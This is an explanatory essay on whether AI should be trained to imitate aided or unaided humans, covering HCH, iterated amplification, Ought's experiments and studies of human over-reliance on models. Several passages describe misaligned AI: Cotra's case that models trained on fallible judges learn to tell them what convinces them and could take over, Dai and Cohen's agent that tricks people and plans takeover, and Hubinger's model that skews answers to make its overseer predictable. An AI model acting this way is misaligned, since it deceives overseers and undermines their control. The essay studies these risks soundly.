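Ought, a non-profit research organisation, investigated whether people can divide thinking in this way. It called the idea factored cognition, which means breaking a complex piece of thinking into small tasks that people can do without knowing the context. From September to November 2018, it ran a relay in which volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before someone new took over. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

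The 103 players started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, a chain of 41 players made progress but never found a one-line bug that was hard to spot in ten minutes. Some documents grew so long that a player could spend the whole turn reading. One participant recalled making the most progress when earlier players had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole problem.

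Four out of 40 is a low score, but the players spent only 48 hours on the problems in total, an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem. A single person might have needed that long for some of them. Ought did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

A relay also differs from HCH because its players leave for good. In HCH, Hugh waits for answers to his subquestions and then carries on, so at least one copy understands why each question was asked. In 2019, Ought moved on to software called Mosaic, which organises subquestions as a tree and shows each person only their own part. Ought also switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of answers. It said its experiments at that stage were a way to improve the setup, and that it was not yet trying to gather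 results about the tasks themselves.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who is more hopeful about the general approach, had predicted the poor result before anyone played. He guessed that a relay would take more than fifty times as long as he would on one problem, or over 250 hours of work in 1,500 ten-minute turns. He would have been significantly more optimistic if each person had half an hour. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against ten-minute turns than against dividing problems in general.

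### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, also expected the relay to fail, but he drew a much broader conclusion. In a deliberately one-sided post, he described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and asked why anyone would expect one to work well. He thinks most real bureaucrats want to help, but their organisations still perform badly because coordination is hard. He accepts that some work divides well, as on a production line. But he argues that solving AI alignment this way would mean dividing a huge number of subproblems, and one that people can't divide could ruin the whole effort.

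Wei Dai replied that HCH lacks two features of real organisations. Employees have conflicting interests, while copies of one person presumably share theirs. Employees are also expensive, so firms have to limit how many people they use for coordination, whereas HCH can always add more. Wentworth answered from his experience at start-ups of about twenty people. He said that hardly anyone there was trying to take undue credit, yet they still had plenty of coordination problems. Part of the difficulty is finding out how much a request will burden somebody else or whose contribution made the difference, and even people who want exactly the same thing have to do that.

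Shah also argued that every position in the tree uses the same model, so a developer can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and apply it everywhere, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if success depends on it, researchers should be testing it on people now. Shah added that after 100 rounds of training with two subquestions per step, the model roughly approximates a team of 2<sup>100</sup> people, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which could use strategies that no human organisation has tried. Wentworth was unimpressed, because the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

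He also worried about which messages would reach the top of such a tree. Someone far down might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else, with a persuasive argument attached. Whoever receives this might pass it on. In a large enough tree, there would be many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those that people found hardest to resist, whether or not they were true. This could happen even if no one in the tree had bad intentions. A commenter suggested giving the people in the tree a laboratory so that they could check claims by experiment, and Wentworth agreed that this would make him a lot more optimistic.

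The argument from bureaucracy is most convincing against the full tree, but iterated amplification doesn't require anyone to run the full tree or to divide a problem completely. In each round, one person with several copies of the model only has to do better than one copy alone. Researchers can test this much more modest requirement with ordinary people and existing models.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has written about AI risk, proposed a related test called sandwiching, in which a non-expert works with an expert model and tries to do as well as a human expert. Wentworth thought he already knew how that would turn out, because it resembles a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract. The lawyer knows the law and the owner knows what the business needs, but Wentworth would expect a better contract from an owner who was also a legal expert. Shah replied that an owner who could study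 the relevant law for a year might do just as well, and that HCH might provide the equivalent of that year. Wentworth saw no reason to expect that of HCH, since nobody in it gets to think for a year.

### Are judges more accurate with AI help?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested judges who lacked expertise. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first answered alone, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, and could change their answer. They knew the model was right most of the time. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its own answer was correct for exactly three of the four.

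Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, so their aided judgements are clearly the better training targets of the two. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, which was significantly better than the aided participants in the statistical sense. Amplification requires the person and the model together to beat the model alone, and here they did slightly worse. Training the model to copy these aided judgements would probably have made it less accurate.

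The main problem was that people followed the model when it was wrong. The model's own answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, one for each participant. Participants answered 72 of those correctly (38%), compared with about 82% of the other questions. Even the 38% overstates how well participants resisted the model's errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both.

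Before they started talking, half of the participants also read arguments that a model had written for both answers. Reading them had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis, it helped when the model was wrong.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found a similar pattern in a more practical task. Participants reported illegal online content under the European Union's Digital Services Act and identified the legal provision that applied. The experiment compared conventional AI explanations with "evaluative AI", which generally gives people evidence for and against the options instead of a recommendation to accept or reject. When the AI was correct, accuracy was 86.7% with conventional explanations and 82.0% with evaluative AI, not a reliable difference, and people with conventional explanations decided faster. When the AI was wrong, accuracy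 fell substantially. Evaluative AI reduced this drop overall, but it did not stop people from removing too much when the AI applied the law too broadly.

This kind of help seems worth the extra time it takes in a training loop. The person is there to supply what the model lacks, so their judgement is most valuable when the model is wrong. A judge who is quick and accurate only when the model is right adds nothing to the target.

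Bonuses did not significantly improve judges' overall accuracy in two studies, so lack of effort may not explain their results. Recchia and colleagues told half of their participants about a possible £6 bonus. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested bonuses more directly, by paying raters extra for correct ratings. Without a bonus, raters were more accurate with an assistant that supplied search results and evidence than they were alone. When raters were offered a bonus, the assistant's benefit shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The bonus also did not significantly reduce over-reliance on the AI. Better raters might still behave differently.

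Earlier results had been more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and think much of the improvement may have come from a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. On the factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The strategy depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, so it should help less as models improve.

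More time for research didn't solve the problem either. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. Some participants also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them, but this gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong.

Imitating people who have AI help may work better for creating content than for making decisions. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while there were gains in content creation. The combination also tended to do best when the person alone was better than the AI. So drafts that experts write with AI help might be useful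 training targets even where judgements that novices make with it are not. But fewer people will have that advantage over the AI as models overtake more experts.

Recchia and colleagues also tried imitating the aided judges, on a small scale. For each participant, they gave GPT-3.5 a transcript from that participant, told it to use the same questioning strategy, and tested it on 72 new questions. The bonus required an improvement of ten percentage points over the model's usual 75%. No participant's transcripts achieved that, although those of one person who had held unusually long conversations came close, at 84.9%. Putting a single transcript in a prompt is a much weaker form of imitation than training, and most of the transcripts came from people who had done no better than the model they were questioning.

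## The case that training will go beyond imitation

Imitation is a realistic plan for advanced AI only if developers are willing to rely on it alone. Many researchers expect they won't be, because a system trained by reward can find methods that no demonstrator would have shown it. A company that trained its AI only to imitate people would fall behind competitors that used reward, whether or not those people had AI help.

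### What happened in Go

The board game Go allows an unusually clean comparison, because Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built strong programs both with and without human games. For AlphaGo, it first trained a neural network to predict strong players' moves in about 30 million positions from an online server. The network picked the human's move 57% of the time, according to DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature*. DeepMind then trained a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself and rewarding it for winning. The trained copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. The full program, which also searched through possible continuations, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016.

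AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games at all. It started from random moves and repeated this loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and usually finds a better move than its network would have suggested alone.
2. The game ends, and the rules determine who won.
3. The network trains to predict both the moves that the search favoured and the winner.
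4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of starting training.

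Step 3 is still a kind of copying. The network imitates its own search, much as the model in iterated amplification imitates a person with assistants, except that no human judgement is needed because the rules determine who wins each game. Go is an extremely favourable case for this method, since practice requires only computing time and the winner is always identified correctly. The result shows that human examples can hold a system back, but a developer who wants to build a good legal adviser has no comparable rules for scoring its advice.

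### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, expect the same thing to happen well beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, and that new theorems and inventions aren't in that data anyway. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form that software can check. It started with around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using the checker. AlphaProof became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

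Silver and Sutton think human judgement also limits what AI can achieve. In preference training, experts usually judge an answer before anyone has seen what it leads to. If they don't appreciate a better strategy, training moves the model away from it. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. A person who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. A language tutor could learn from its students' exam results, and a program that designs materials could learn from tests of their strength.

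Any single measurement may be a poor substitute for what the user wants. Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For somebody who wants to get fitter, these could include heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would correct this network over time, so a little human feedback could steer a lot of automatic learning. This is only a sketch, and it brings back the problem from the transit example, because a capable system may learn to satisfy users by misleading them.

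Their essay is more convincing about where training ends than about where it begins. They say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" but give no figures. They also acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems succeeded in simulators but never extended to open-ended tasks, and that human text gave language models the breadth those systems lacked. Even AlphaProof began with human proofs. So human work looks very useful as a starting point, and the dispute is over whether a developer has any reason to stop there. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on learning from experience. *Learning from experience* (2026) puts the company's reported first funding round at around one billion dollars.

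### The easiest route

Ajeya Cotra makes a related prediction based on developers' incentives in her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures*, published on the blog Cold Takes. She considers a method she calls human feedback on diverse tasks, in which the developer uses reinforcement learning to train increasingly powerful agents on many kinds of task, with rewards partly from people and partly from automatic checks. Cotra thinks this is the easiest route to AI powerful enough to transform the world, and that without special precautions it probably ends with AI systems taking over.

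She thinks the danger comes from training a model to get high scores from evaluators who can be wrong. She imagines the medieval Catholic Church training an AI in the 1400s with its brightest scholars as judges. That AI would score best by telling the scholars what they found convincing, whether or not it was true. Better judges would help only up to a point. A developer might have sixth-graders evaluate how honestly the model talks to third-graders, then have ninth-graders evaluate how it talks to sixth-graders, and so on, hoping that it learns to be honest with everyone. But the series has to end somewhere, and a model that understood its situation could behave as if the best available judges were always watching.

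Cotra considers amplification as a possible solution, along with debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. She points out that even if researchers get one of these to work, it might need more computation or data than plain feedback, since learning something can be much easier than explaining it to a person. Developers would then be under a lot of pressure to cut corners. They would presumably be under even more pressure if they were training AI to imitate unaided people, because that requires someone who can already do the task.

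This is a forecast about what companies will do by default. Cotra says that takeover isn't inevitable, and that if people avoid it, it will probably be because enough of them got worried and switched to a safer method. Her argument therefore shows that a developer would have to give something up to choose imitation, not that imitation is impossible. Two people had already argued in some detail about how much the developer would have to give up.

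### What a human imitation costs

In the 2019 discussion of Michael Cohen's household proposal, Wei Dai suggested that a safe imitation of a person would be more expensive to train than an equally capable agent. He argued that many of the programs that training could produce would count as human-level AI, but only a few would resemble a particular group of people closely enough to be safe. Finding one of those few would take more computing power and more data about those people, which is expensive to collect.

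Cohen thought that acting as an agent and imitating people were about equally hard. An agent has to model the world, including the people in it, and an imitator has to model people, including their models of the world. The agent also has to plan, which takes time.

Dai replied that developers would use a crude method with a lot of computing power to produce a clever agent, which would then learn about people efficiently for itself. With imitation, the crude method has to learn about people directly. Cohen said this compared a general agent with a predictor already trained on humans. Developers could also use the crude method to find a clever general predictor and then show it the household, and he saw no reason to think that clever predictors are rarer than clever agents.

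Dai and Cohen also disagreed about irrelevant detail. An agent can model people as roughly as its task allows, while an imitator is penalised for every habit it fails to predict. Dai's examples included errors caused by quirks of human physiology, and pictures that happen to trigger a memory. Predicting such details doesn't make the imitation safer or more useful, but the imitator has no way to distinguish them from the details that matter, so it might use a lot of its capacity on them. Cohen expected the effect to be small. The household's task determines most of what its members type, so an imitator with limited capacity would learn the task and their approach to it first. Most of the remaining error would come from the quirks, which he thought were safe to get wrong. He added that an agent has to consider how people would react to many plans that it never carries out, whereas the imitator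 only has to predict people in the situations they are actually in.

Cohen conceded that many tasks favour the agent, since chess requires no model of people and driving requires only a coarse one. But he did not concede this for the task that worried them both, taking over the world, because an agent attempting that would have to predict how people reason strategically and what would make them suspicious. Dai granted this for the sake of argument, but said the agent would still need only a rough idea of human values, basically that people would oppose its plans, while a safe imitation would need an accurate one.

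Dai gave an example that is hard to answer, in which an agent and an imitator are both trying to trick the same person into revealing a password. The agent can model the target directly and try out many approaches on the model. The imitator models a household member, so it can only use that person's vague picture of the target. Cohen agreed that the agent would be much better at this, but he cared about whether a careful team with more computing power could get useful imitations before a reckless team got a dangerous agent. On his simplest estimate, a careful team with ten times as much computing power could be running about ten imitations by the time the reckless team succeeded. It might run many more if training takes far more computing power than running the finished model.

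But the reckless team can benefit before it reaches its final goal. Dai pointed out that the team could build a cheaper agent for jobs that involve little understanding of people, sell the agent's work, and buy more computers with the proceeds. Cohen replied, "Good point." This argument seems to be the strongest part of Dai's case, and it doesn't depend on who was right about target size.

Language models have since given Cohen some support. Predicting human text proved a practical way to get broad competence, and as Silver and Sutton say, it succeeded where training by reward alone had not. However, Dai was asking about imitations accurate enough to be as safe as the people they copy, and a model can be very capable without being that accurate.

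### Copying someone who is still learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation can capture what a person can do at one moment but not how that person learns over time. A new employee, for example, may be no use in January and the office expert by December. If Byrnes is right, an imitation of a scientist would lack the ability to keep learning, which is what makes the scientist valuable.

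Byrnes put this to Cole Wyeth, who had proposed a safety plan built on imitating people, and suggested a test with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. AlphaZero would learn by self-play until it reached a rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level. A second network would be trained on records of every stage of that progress. Its weights would then be frozen, and it would have to continue the improvement up to 3500 with no practice of its own. Byrnes was sure that this would fail, and Wyeth at first agreed. Wyeth later said that a future imitator could do it if it had the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would.

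The essayist Gwern Branwen sketched how a language model might teach itself Go. A board has 361 points, so the model could write out a position, with an estimate of the value of each move, in a few hundred tokens. It could then list the 14 most promising moves and the best replies to each, correct its original estimates, and train on the corrected version. This may well work, as Byrnes more or less accepted. But the model would then be changing its weights to match the results of its own lookahead, as AlphaGo Zero did, and would no longer be learning to imitate people.

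A developer who relies on imitation must therefore either freeze the weights, which stops the model from learning, or keep updating them by some other procedure, in which case the argument that imitators are safe no longer covers the result. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man program trained to copy players who are all very kind to the ghosts. Once it starts learning from the score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth answered that the developer could find the learning procedure by imitation too, by searching a large family of procedures for the one that learns the way a given person does. Byrnes accepted this in principle, but trying out learning procedures takes an enormous amount of computation, because each one has to run for a long time before anybody can see what it does.

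*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the full argument, using the example of Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe before or after that month, since its training text includes people at both levels, but can't imitate the change itself in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about. A system such as AlphaZero improves through millions of updates to its weights, each building on earlier ones. An imitator with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of all those updates using only the temporary activity inside its network. Byrnes allows that models can imitate a few such updates, which is roughly what happens when they pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt.

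Commenters objected that a language model can write down what it has worked out and read it again later, so it doesn't have to do all its learning in one pass through the network. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about a model whose training text contains no linear algebra. The developer gives it several linear algebra textbooks to read, without changing its weights, and asks it to solve hard problems that the books don't cover. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build these ideas on top of each other, and it starts again from the first layer for every new token. Byrnes argued that the model's own notes don't help, because it can't follow them any more than it can follow the textbooks.

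One commenter thought the notes could help a lot, because they feed conclusions from the model's last layer back to its first. A model might learn to write explanations that suit its early layers, so that each pass starts from a better summary than the one before. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so this remains open. The commenter was also unsure whether pretraining would ever produce that skill, and suggested that reinforcement learning could. If so, the model would keep learning because someone had trained it to do more than imitate.

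Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change its weights, and many researchers regard the lack of continual learning as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI. A developer committed to imitation could get around this by regularly retraining the model on people's latest work. The model would then advance only as fast as the people did, and they would have to learn without AI for the new data to count as unaided. For a job that a competent professional can do today, such as routine code review, a model that isn't retrained may be good enough. The lack of continual learning matters most for research that takes years, where developers have the most to gain from a more capable system.

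### Predictors that outgrow their sources

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, disputes the assumption made so far that an imitator can't do better than the people it copies. He argues that the training objective sets no such limit, because text can be harder to predict than to write. For example, a web page might list numbers followed by their prime factors. Its author can pick 59 and 61, multiply them, and write "3,599, 59, 61". A model that reads from left to right gets 3,599 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment found, and predicting it well may require understanding the subject better than the scientists did when they started.

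Paul Christiano agreed that a perfect predictor would be far beyond human, but doubted that we can infer much about real ones from this. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of the time hasn't done anything impressive. He also distinguished two ways for a model to be useful. It might work out the answer itself to predict what a person will write, or reach the answer by reproducing the steps a person would write down. He expected AI to transform the world while the second way still mattered a good deal. The answers a model reaches that way depend on the quality of the human steps.

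*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a more vivid example. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s without discovering the laws they follow. An AI trained to predict the next entry in his journal would do better if it worked out those laws. This is a good argument that human records can contain more than their authors knew, but it works because Brahe was recording measurements, which depended on how the planets moved and little on his opinions. The page also cites AlphaGo, which surpassed the humans whose games it learned from. That example is less persuasive because AlphaGo also used search and was rewarded for winning.

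Such knowledge could be hard to extract. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) compares two prompts about Venus. If a user asks where the planet will be on 16 June, a good imitator gives the answer a person would give, mistakes included. If the prompt instead begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the imitator has to predict an observation and can use any pattern it has found.

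Cunningham's main contribution is a simple mathematical model in which imitators beat people. For example, a machine might have three switches, each of which adds a fixed amount to a reading when it is up and subtracts the same amount when it is down. The amounts are 5, 2 and 1, but nobody knows this. Alice sees a reading of 8 with all the switches up, and 4 with only the second one down. From the difference, she learns that the second switch is worth 2. Bob also sees the 8, and then sees 6 with only the third switch down, so he learns that the third is worth 1. Neither of them can work out the reading with both of those switches down, but a computer trained on both their records can calculate it as 8 − 4 − 2 = 2.

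Combining what different people know in this way is one of five advantages Cunningham identifies. A model can also answer each question as a specialist would, because people mostly write about what they know. It can average out random mistakes and spot patterns that people overlook. Finally, it can learn a skill that people have but can't explain, such as recognising a persuasive paragraph, and use that skill to write persuasive paragraphs. This last advantage goes beyond imitation, because the developer has to search for outputs that score well, as in preference training.

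In the same model, imitators can also do worse than people. If Alice and Bob write down only some of what they saw, the computer has less information than they do. If they also write down guesses about settings they have never tried, the guesses dilute the good data. A developer who collects unaided work would therefore want many people with different expertise, each writing only about what they know. Cunningham found little clear evidence of models beating the best humans through imitation alone. Language models have become far more capable since then, but developers have also trained them with rewards, so their successes don't show what imitation alone could have done.

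Chess provides a cleaner test. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on human games to see whether they could outplay the people they learned from, an effect the researchers called "transcendence". One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, roughly the level of a casual player. It performed at about 1500 when it chose its most probable move nearly every time, instead of sampling moves as often as people play them. Choosing this way is in effect taking a vote among the players, and because weak players make many different mistakes, the move that most of them would choose is often a decent one.

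This is evidence that training on unaided human data doesn't have to limit a model to the level of the people who produced it. But the gain depends on those people making different mistakes. A network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers put down to a lack of diversity in the data. Voting also can't help when nearly everyone misses the same thing, as the peer reviewers did with the deliberately inserted flaw.

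## Whether HCH favours aided or unaided humans

HCH is meant to improve on one person's answers by having copies of that person divide up a question. Casual chess players can make a similar but smaller gain by voting on moves, which lets the group beat any one of them. Those who favour imitating AI-aided humans and those who favour imitating unaided humans can both cite HCH in support. Hugh, the person being copied, always has a machine to consult, which makes his answers look AI-aided, but the machine only gives the answers he would give.

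### A tree with only people in it

Two lines are enough to write down iterated amplification, the training loop that aims at HCH. Let *H* be a person and *A(n)* the model after round *n*:

$$A(0) = \mathrm{imitate}(H)$$

$$A(n+1) = \mathrm{imitate}(H \text{ with } A(n))$$

Here "*H* with *A(n)*" means the person answering a question after putting subquestions to copies of *A(n)*. Suppose imitation is exact, so the model gives each answer exactly as often as the person would. Then *A(0)* is as good as *H*, *A(1)* is as good as *H* consulting copies of *H*, and *A(2)* adds another layer of copies below those. However many rounds the developer runs, there is nothing in the result except people. If a further round changes nothing, the loop has reached a fixed point:

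$$A^* = H \text{ with } A^*$$

That equation is the definition of HCH. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) bases his hope that this scheme is safe on that definition. Because the limit is "composed entirely of humans" and the developer controls what those humans do, he thinks the developer should be able to ensure that the system's power comes from them and not from ideas that spread because people find them hard to resist. On this view, HCH is the combined work of many unaided humans.

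Multiplying someone's work doesn't always improve it, though. Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment* gives the example of a four-year-old, whose views on political economy wouldn't improve even with unlimited help from copies of the same child, because the child wouldn't know to ask how to approach the question. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an adult with a few days to think is past the threshold where such help becomes useful.

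A group of well-meaning people can also do something that none of them would endorse. In a post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky imagines a system that uses Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks. The system's parts don't understand the technique or the thoughts that use it, so they can't tell whether the whole system is using it for good or evil. He concludes that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, and that the scheme must rest on some narrower assumption, which he could not identify.

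### A person at a screen

The argument for counting HCH as aided work starts with how a developer would collect the data. Amplification is meant for tasks that unaided people can't demonstrate or judge well, such as designing the transit system. If they could, the developer could stop at *A(0)*.

From *A(1)* onwards, every target comes from a person using a model. At round six, for example, the person types questions to an AI system and writes up the replies. This is AI-aided work by any ordinary definition, and a rule like ICML's ban on LLMs would forbid it. Christiano and colleagues say the expert's role shifts over time from supplying answers to coordinating copies of the model, and that a very capable model might eventually choose the subquestions too.

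The finished model doesn't contain a tree of people either, since it answers without asking subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expect it to reach its answers in its own way, perhaps with shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. So "HCH contains only people" describes the answers the model ought to give, not the computation that produces them.

### What happens when the copies are slightly wrong

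If imitation is exact, the disagreement is only about words. A person who consults a perfect copy of a colleague gets the reply the colleague would have given, and so writes the same answer. The auditor would classify that answer as AI-aided, but a tree of unaided people would have produced it too. Hubinger says in a footnote that exact imitation would require infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

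With inexact imitation, the person in each round is responding partly to mistakes that no person made. Suppose everybody asks three subquestions, and the questions go four levels down. The number of answers behind the final one, including the final one itself, is

$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$$

If the model gets each answer wrong 0.1% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one error somewhere in the tree is

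$$1 - 0.999^{121} \approx 11\%$$

A fifth level raises the number of answers to 364 and the chance of an error to about 31%. A sixth raises them to 1,093 and about 66%.

Not every slip affects the final answer, since Hugh may spot a strange reply or find that it makes no difference. The developer could also ask three copies each time and take a majority vote. Two of the three would then have to slip together, which happens about three times in a million, and the chance of any bad answer among the 121 falls to about 0.04%. But voting only works on questions where the good copies will recognise each other's answers as correct. It also doesn't help with a question that the model gets wrong every time, because all three copies will agree.

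In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano compares this problem to computing with unreliable parts, where the step meant to correct errors may add more than it removes. His intuition is that careful people would remove more errors than they add.

An average error rate can also be misleading. Christiano's essay considers training a predictor on random questions, where it could get 99.999% right and still be useless. Almost all random strings are gibberish, so the predictor could fail on every question that makes sense without much effect on its score. He proposes having the predictor generate its practice questions by guessing what a person would ask while working on another question, so that it practises on the kind of question it will face. Similarly, a developer who measured the 0.1% error rate above on customers' questions would know little about the error rate on the odd fragments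 that turn up four levels down.

Some errors might be deliberate. Hubinger describes a model that chooses its answers for their consequences. It gives simpler, less useful replies because they make the person reading them easier to predict, which would help it score well in the next round. He would prefer a "myopic" model, which tries to match its target without regard to the effects of its answers.

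### HCH as a definition and as a target

HCH has two uses, one of which favours unaided humans and the other aided humans. The first is to define a good answer, which is how Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, introduced it on the podcast AXRP (2021). As a definition, HCH favours unaided humans because its authority comes entirely from human judgement.

But accepting the definition doesn't commit anyone to imitation. In one version in Christiano's post, a reinforcement learning algorithm tries to get the highest rating from a person who has consulted that same algorithm. Another uses a market that predicts what the person will say. Christiano guessed that the reinforcement learning version, unlike those based on a predictor or a market, could be as capable as the algorithm behind it.

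HCH's other purpose is to give a developer something to train on, and this requires AI-aided work. Christiano expects a predictor to give better answers if it predicts the whole infinite tree than if it predicts one person who has consulted the predictor, but the tree is harder to implement. Nobody can show the predictor an example of the infinite tree's output, but a developer can get examples of one person consulting a predictor by hiring someone and recording the session.

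As cousin_it objected, more than one set of answers may satisfy the definition, and a training run has to settle on one. *Implementing our considered judgment* uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one such set always exists, as long as answers can be random. More than one can exist even if Hugh breaks questions down instead of just passing them on. Suppose he decides whether White is winning a chess position by asking about the positions that could follow. Chess positions can repeat, so a chain of questions may loop back to its start. If Hugh doesn't notice, either "White wins" or "Black wins" may be a consistent answer throughout the loop.

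The essay also considers a virus-like answer that persuades whoever reads it to give the same answer to every question. Christiano thinks this extreme case is unlikely, partly because a person can answer some questions directly. But he agreed with cousin_it that somebody would have to rule out bad fixed points, and said he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one on its own.

Every part of the final answer traces back to Hugh if training starts from *A(0)*, every chain of questions ends in one he can answer alone, and the copies are exact. Someone who wants HCH therefore has a reason to care about unaided work, even though only the first round uses it.

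### A day to think, and no yesterday

A developer probably couldn't get that first round from existing records of people working without AI, because people in HCH work under very unusual conditions. Rafael Harth, a commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, which differ in who the person is and how long each copy has to think. Time must stop for each copy while it waits for replies. A copy that receives a subquestion knows only what is in the question and what Hugh knew at the start.

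In the same comments, cousin_it asked what such a tree could achieve if it had ten levels and each person had one day and ten questions. That would amount to about 1.1 billion days of thinking, or three million years. Christiano guessed that a tree of roughly this size could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along references to long documents, though he said most people aren't so optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

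Ordinary human work is therefore a poor sample of what HCH's people do. Someone writing a textbook chapter may take months, argue with colleagues and throw away drafts. In an example from the same discussion, Hugh receives a mathematical conjecture that he can't prove. He writes down three smaller results that would be enough to prove it and sends each one to a copy. The copies may have to do the same. A published proof usually includes only the smaller results that worked out. A model trained on an archive of such proofs would learn to write finished mathematics, but not necessarily to delegate parts of a problem to people who know nothing about the rest.

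The same goes for most AI-aided work. When a lawyer drafts a contract with a chatbot over an afternoon, the chatbot doesn't imitate the lawyer, and the lawyer remembers the whole afternoon. A developer who wants HCH has to pay for purpose-made sessions, as Ought did with its ten-minute relays. The developer can at least choose and train the people who take part, and Hubinger notes that only the people whose work is collected need to be able to break problems down.

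### How far labels move towards a model

If those sessions use an imperfect model, some of its habits may pass into the human's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much this happens in a task without clear right answers. In the preregistered study, 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community support during Covid-19. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" under vaccine hesitancy. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

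Each annotator worked in one condition. Some saw no suggestions, others saw a list of labels from GPT-4, with or without a note that the labels came from AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the plain list condition with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and with excerpts from conversations in Boston.

| Measure, New York excerpts | No suggestions | With suggestions |
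|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. Here a label counts as correct if the majority of people chose it, so each model appeared far better when those people had seen its suggestions. The two models' labels also matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the labels of unaided people.

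Annotators with suggestions felt more confident but were no faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators got about 12% of the test questions on basic understanding wrong, with no significant difference between conditions, so the suggestions don't seem to have stopped people from reading.

A human majority approved every label in the aided sets, but this didn't stop the overall pattern of labels from moving a long way towards the model's. A model trained to copy the aided labels would learn to find "Basing decisions on data" nearly five times as often as unaided people did.

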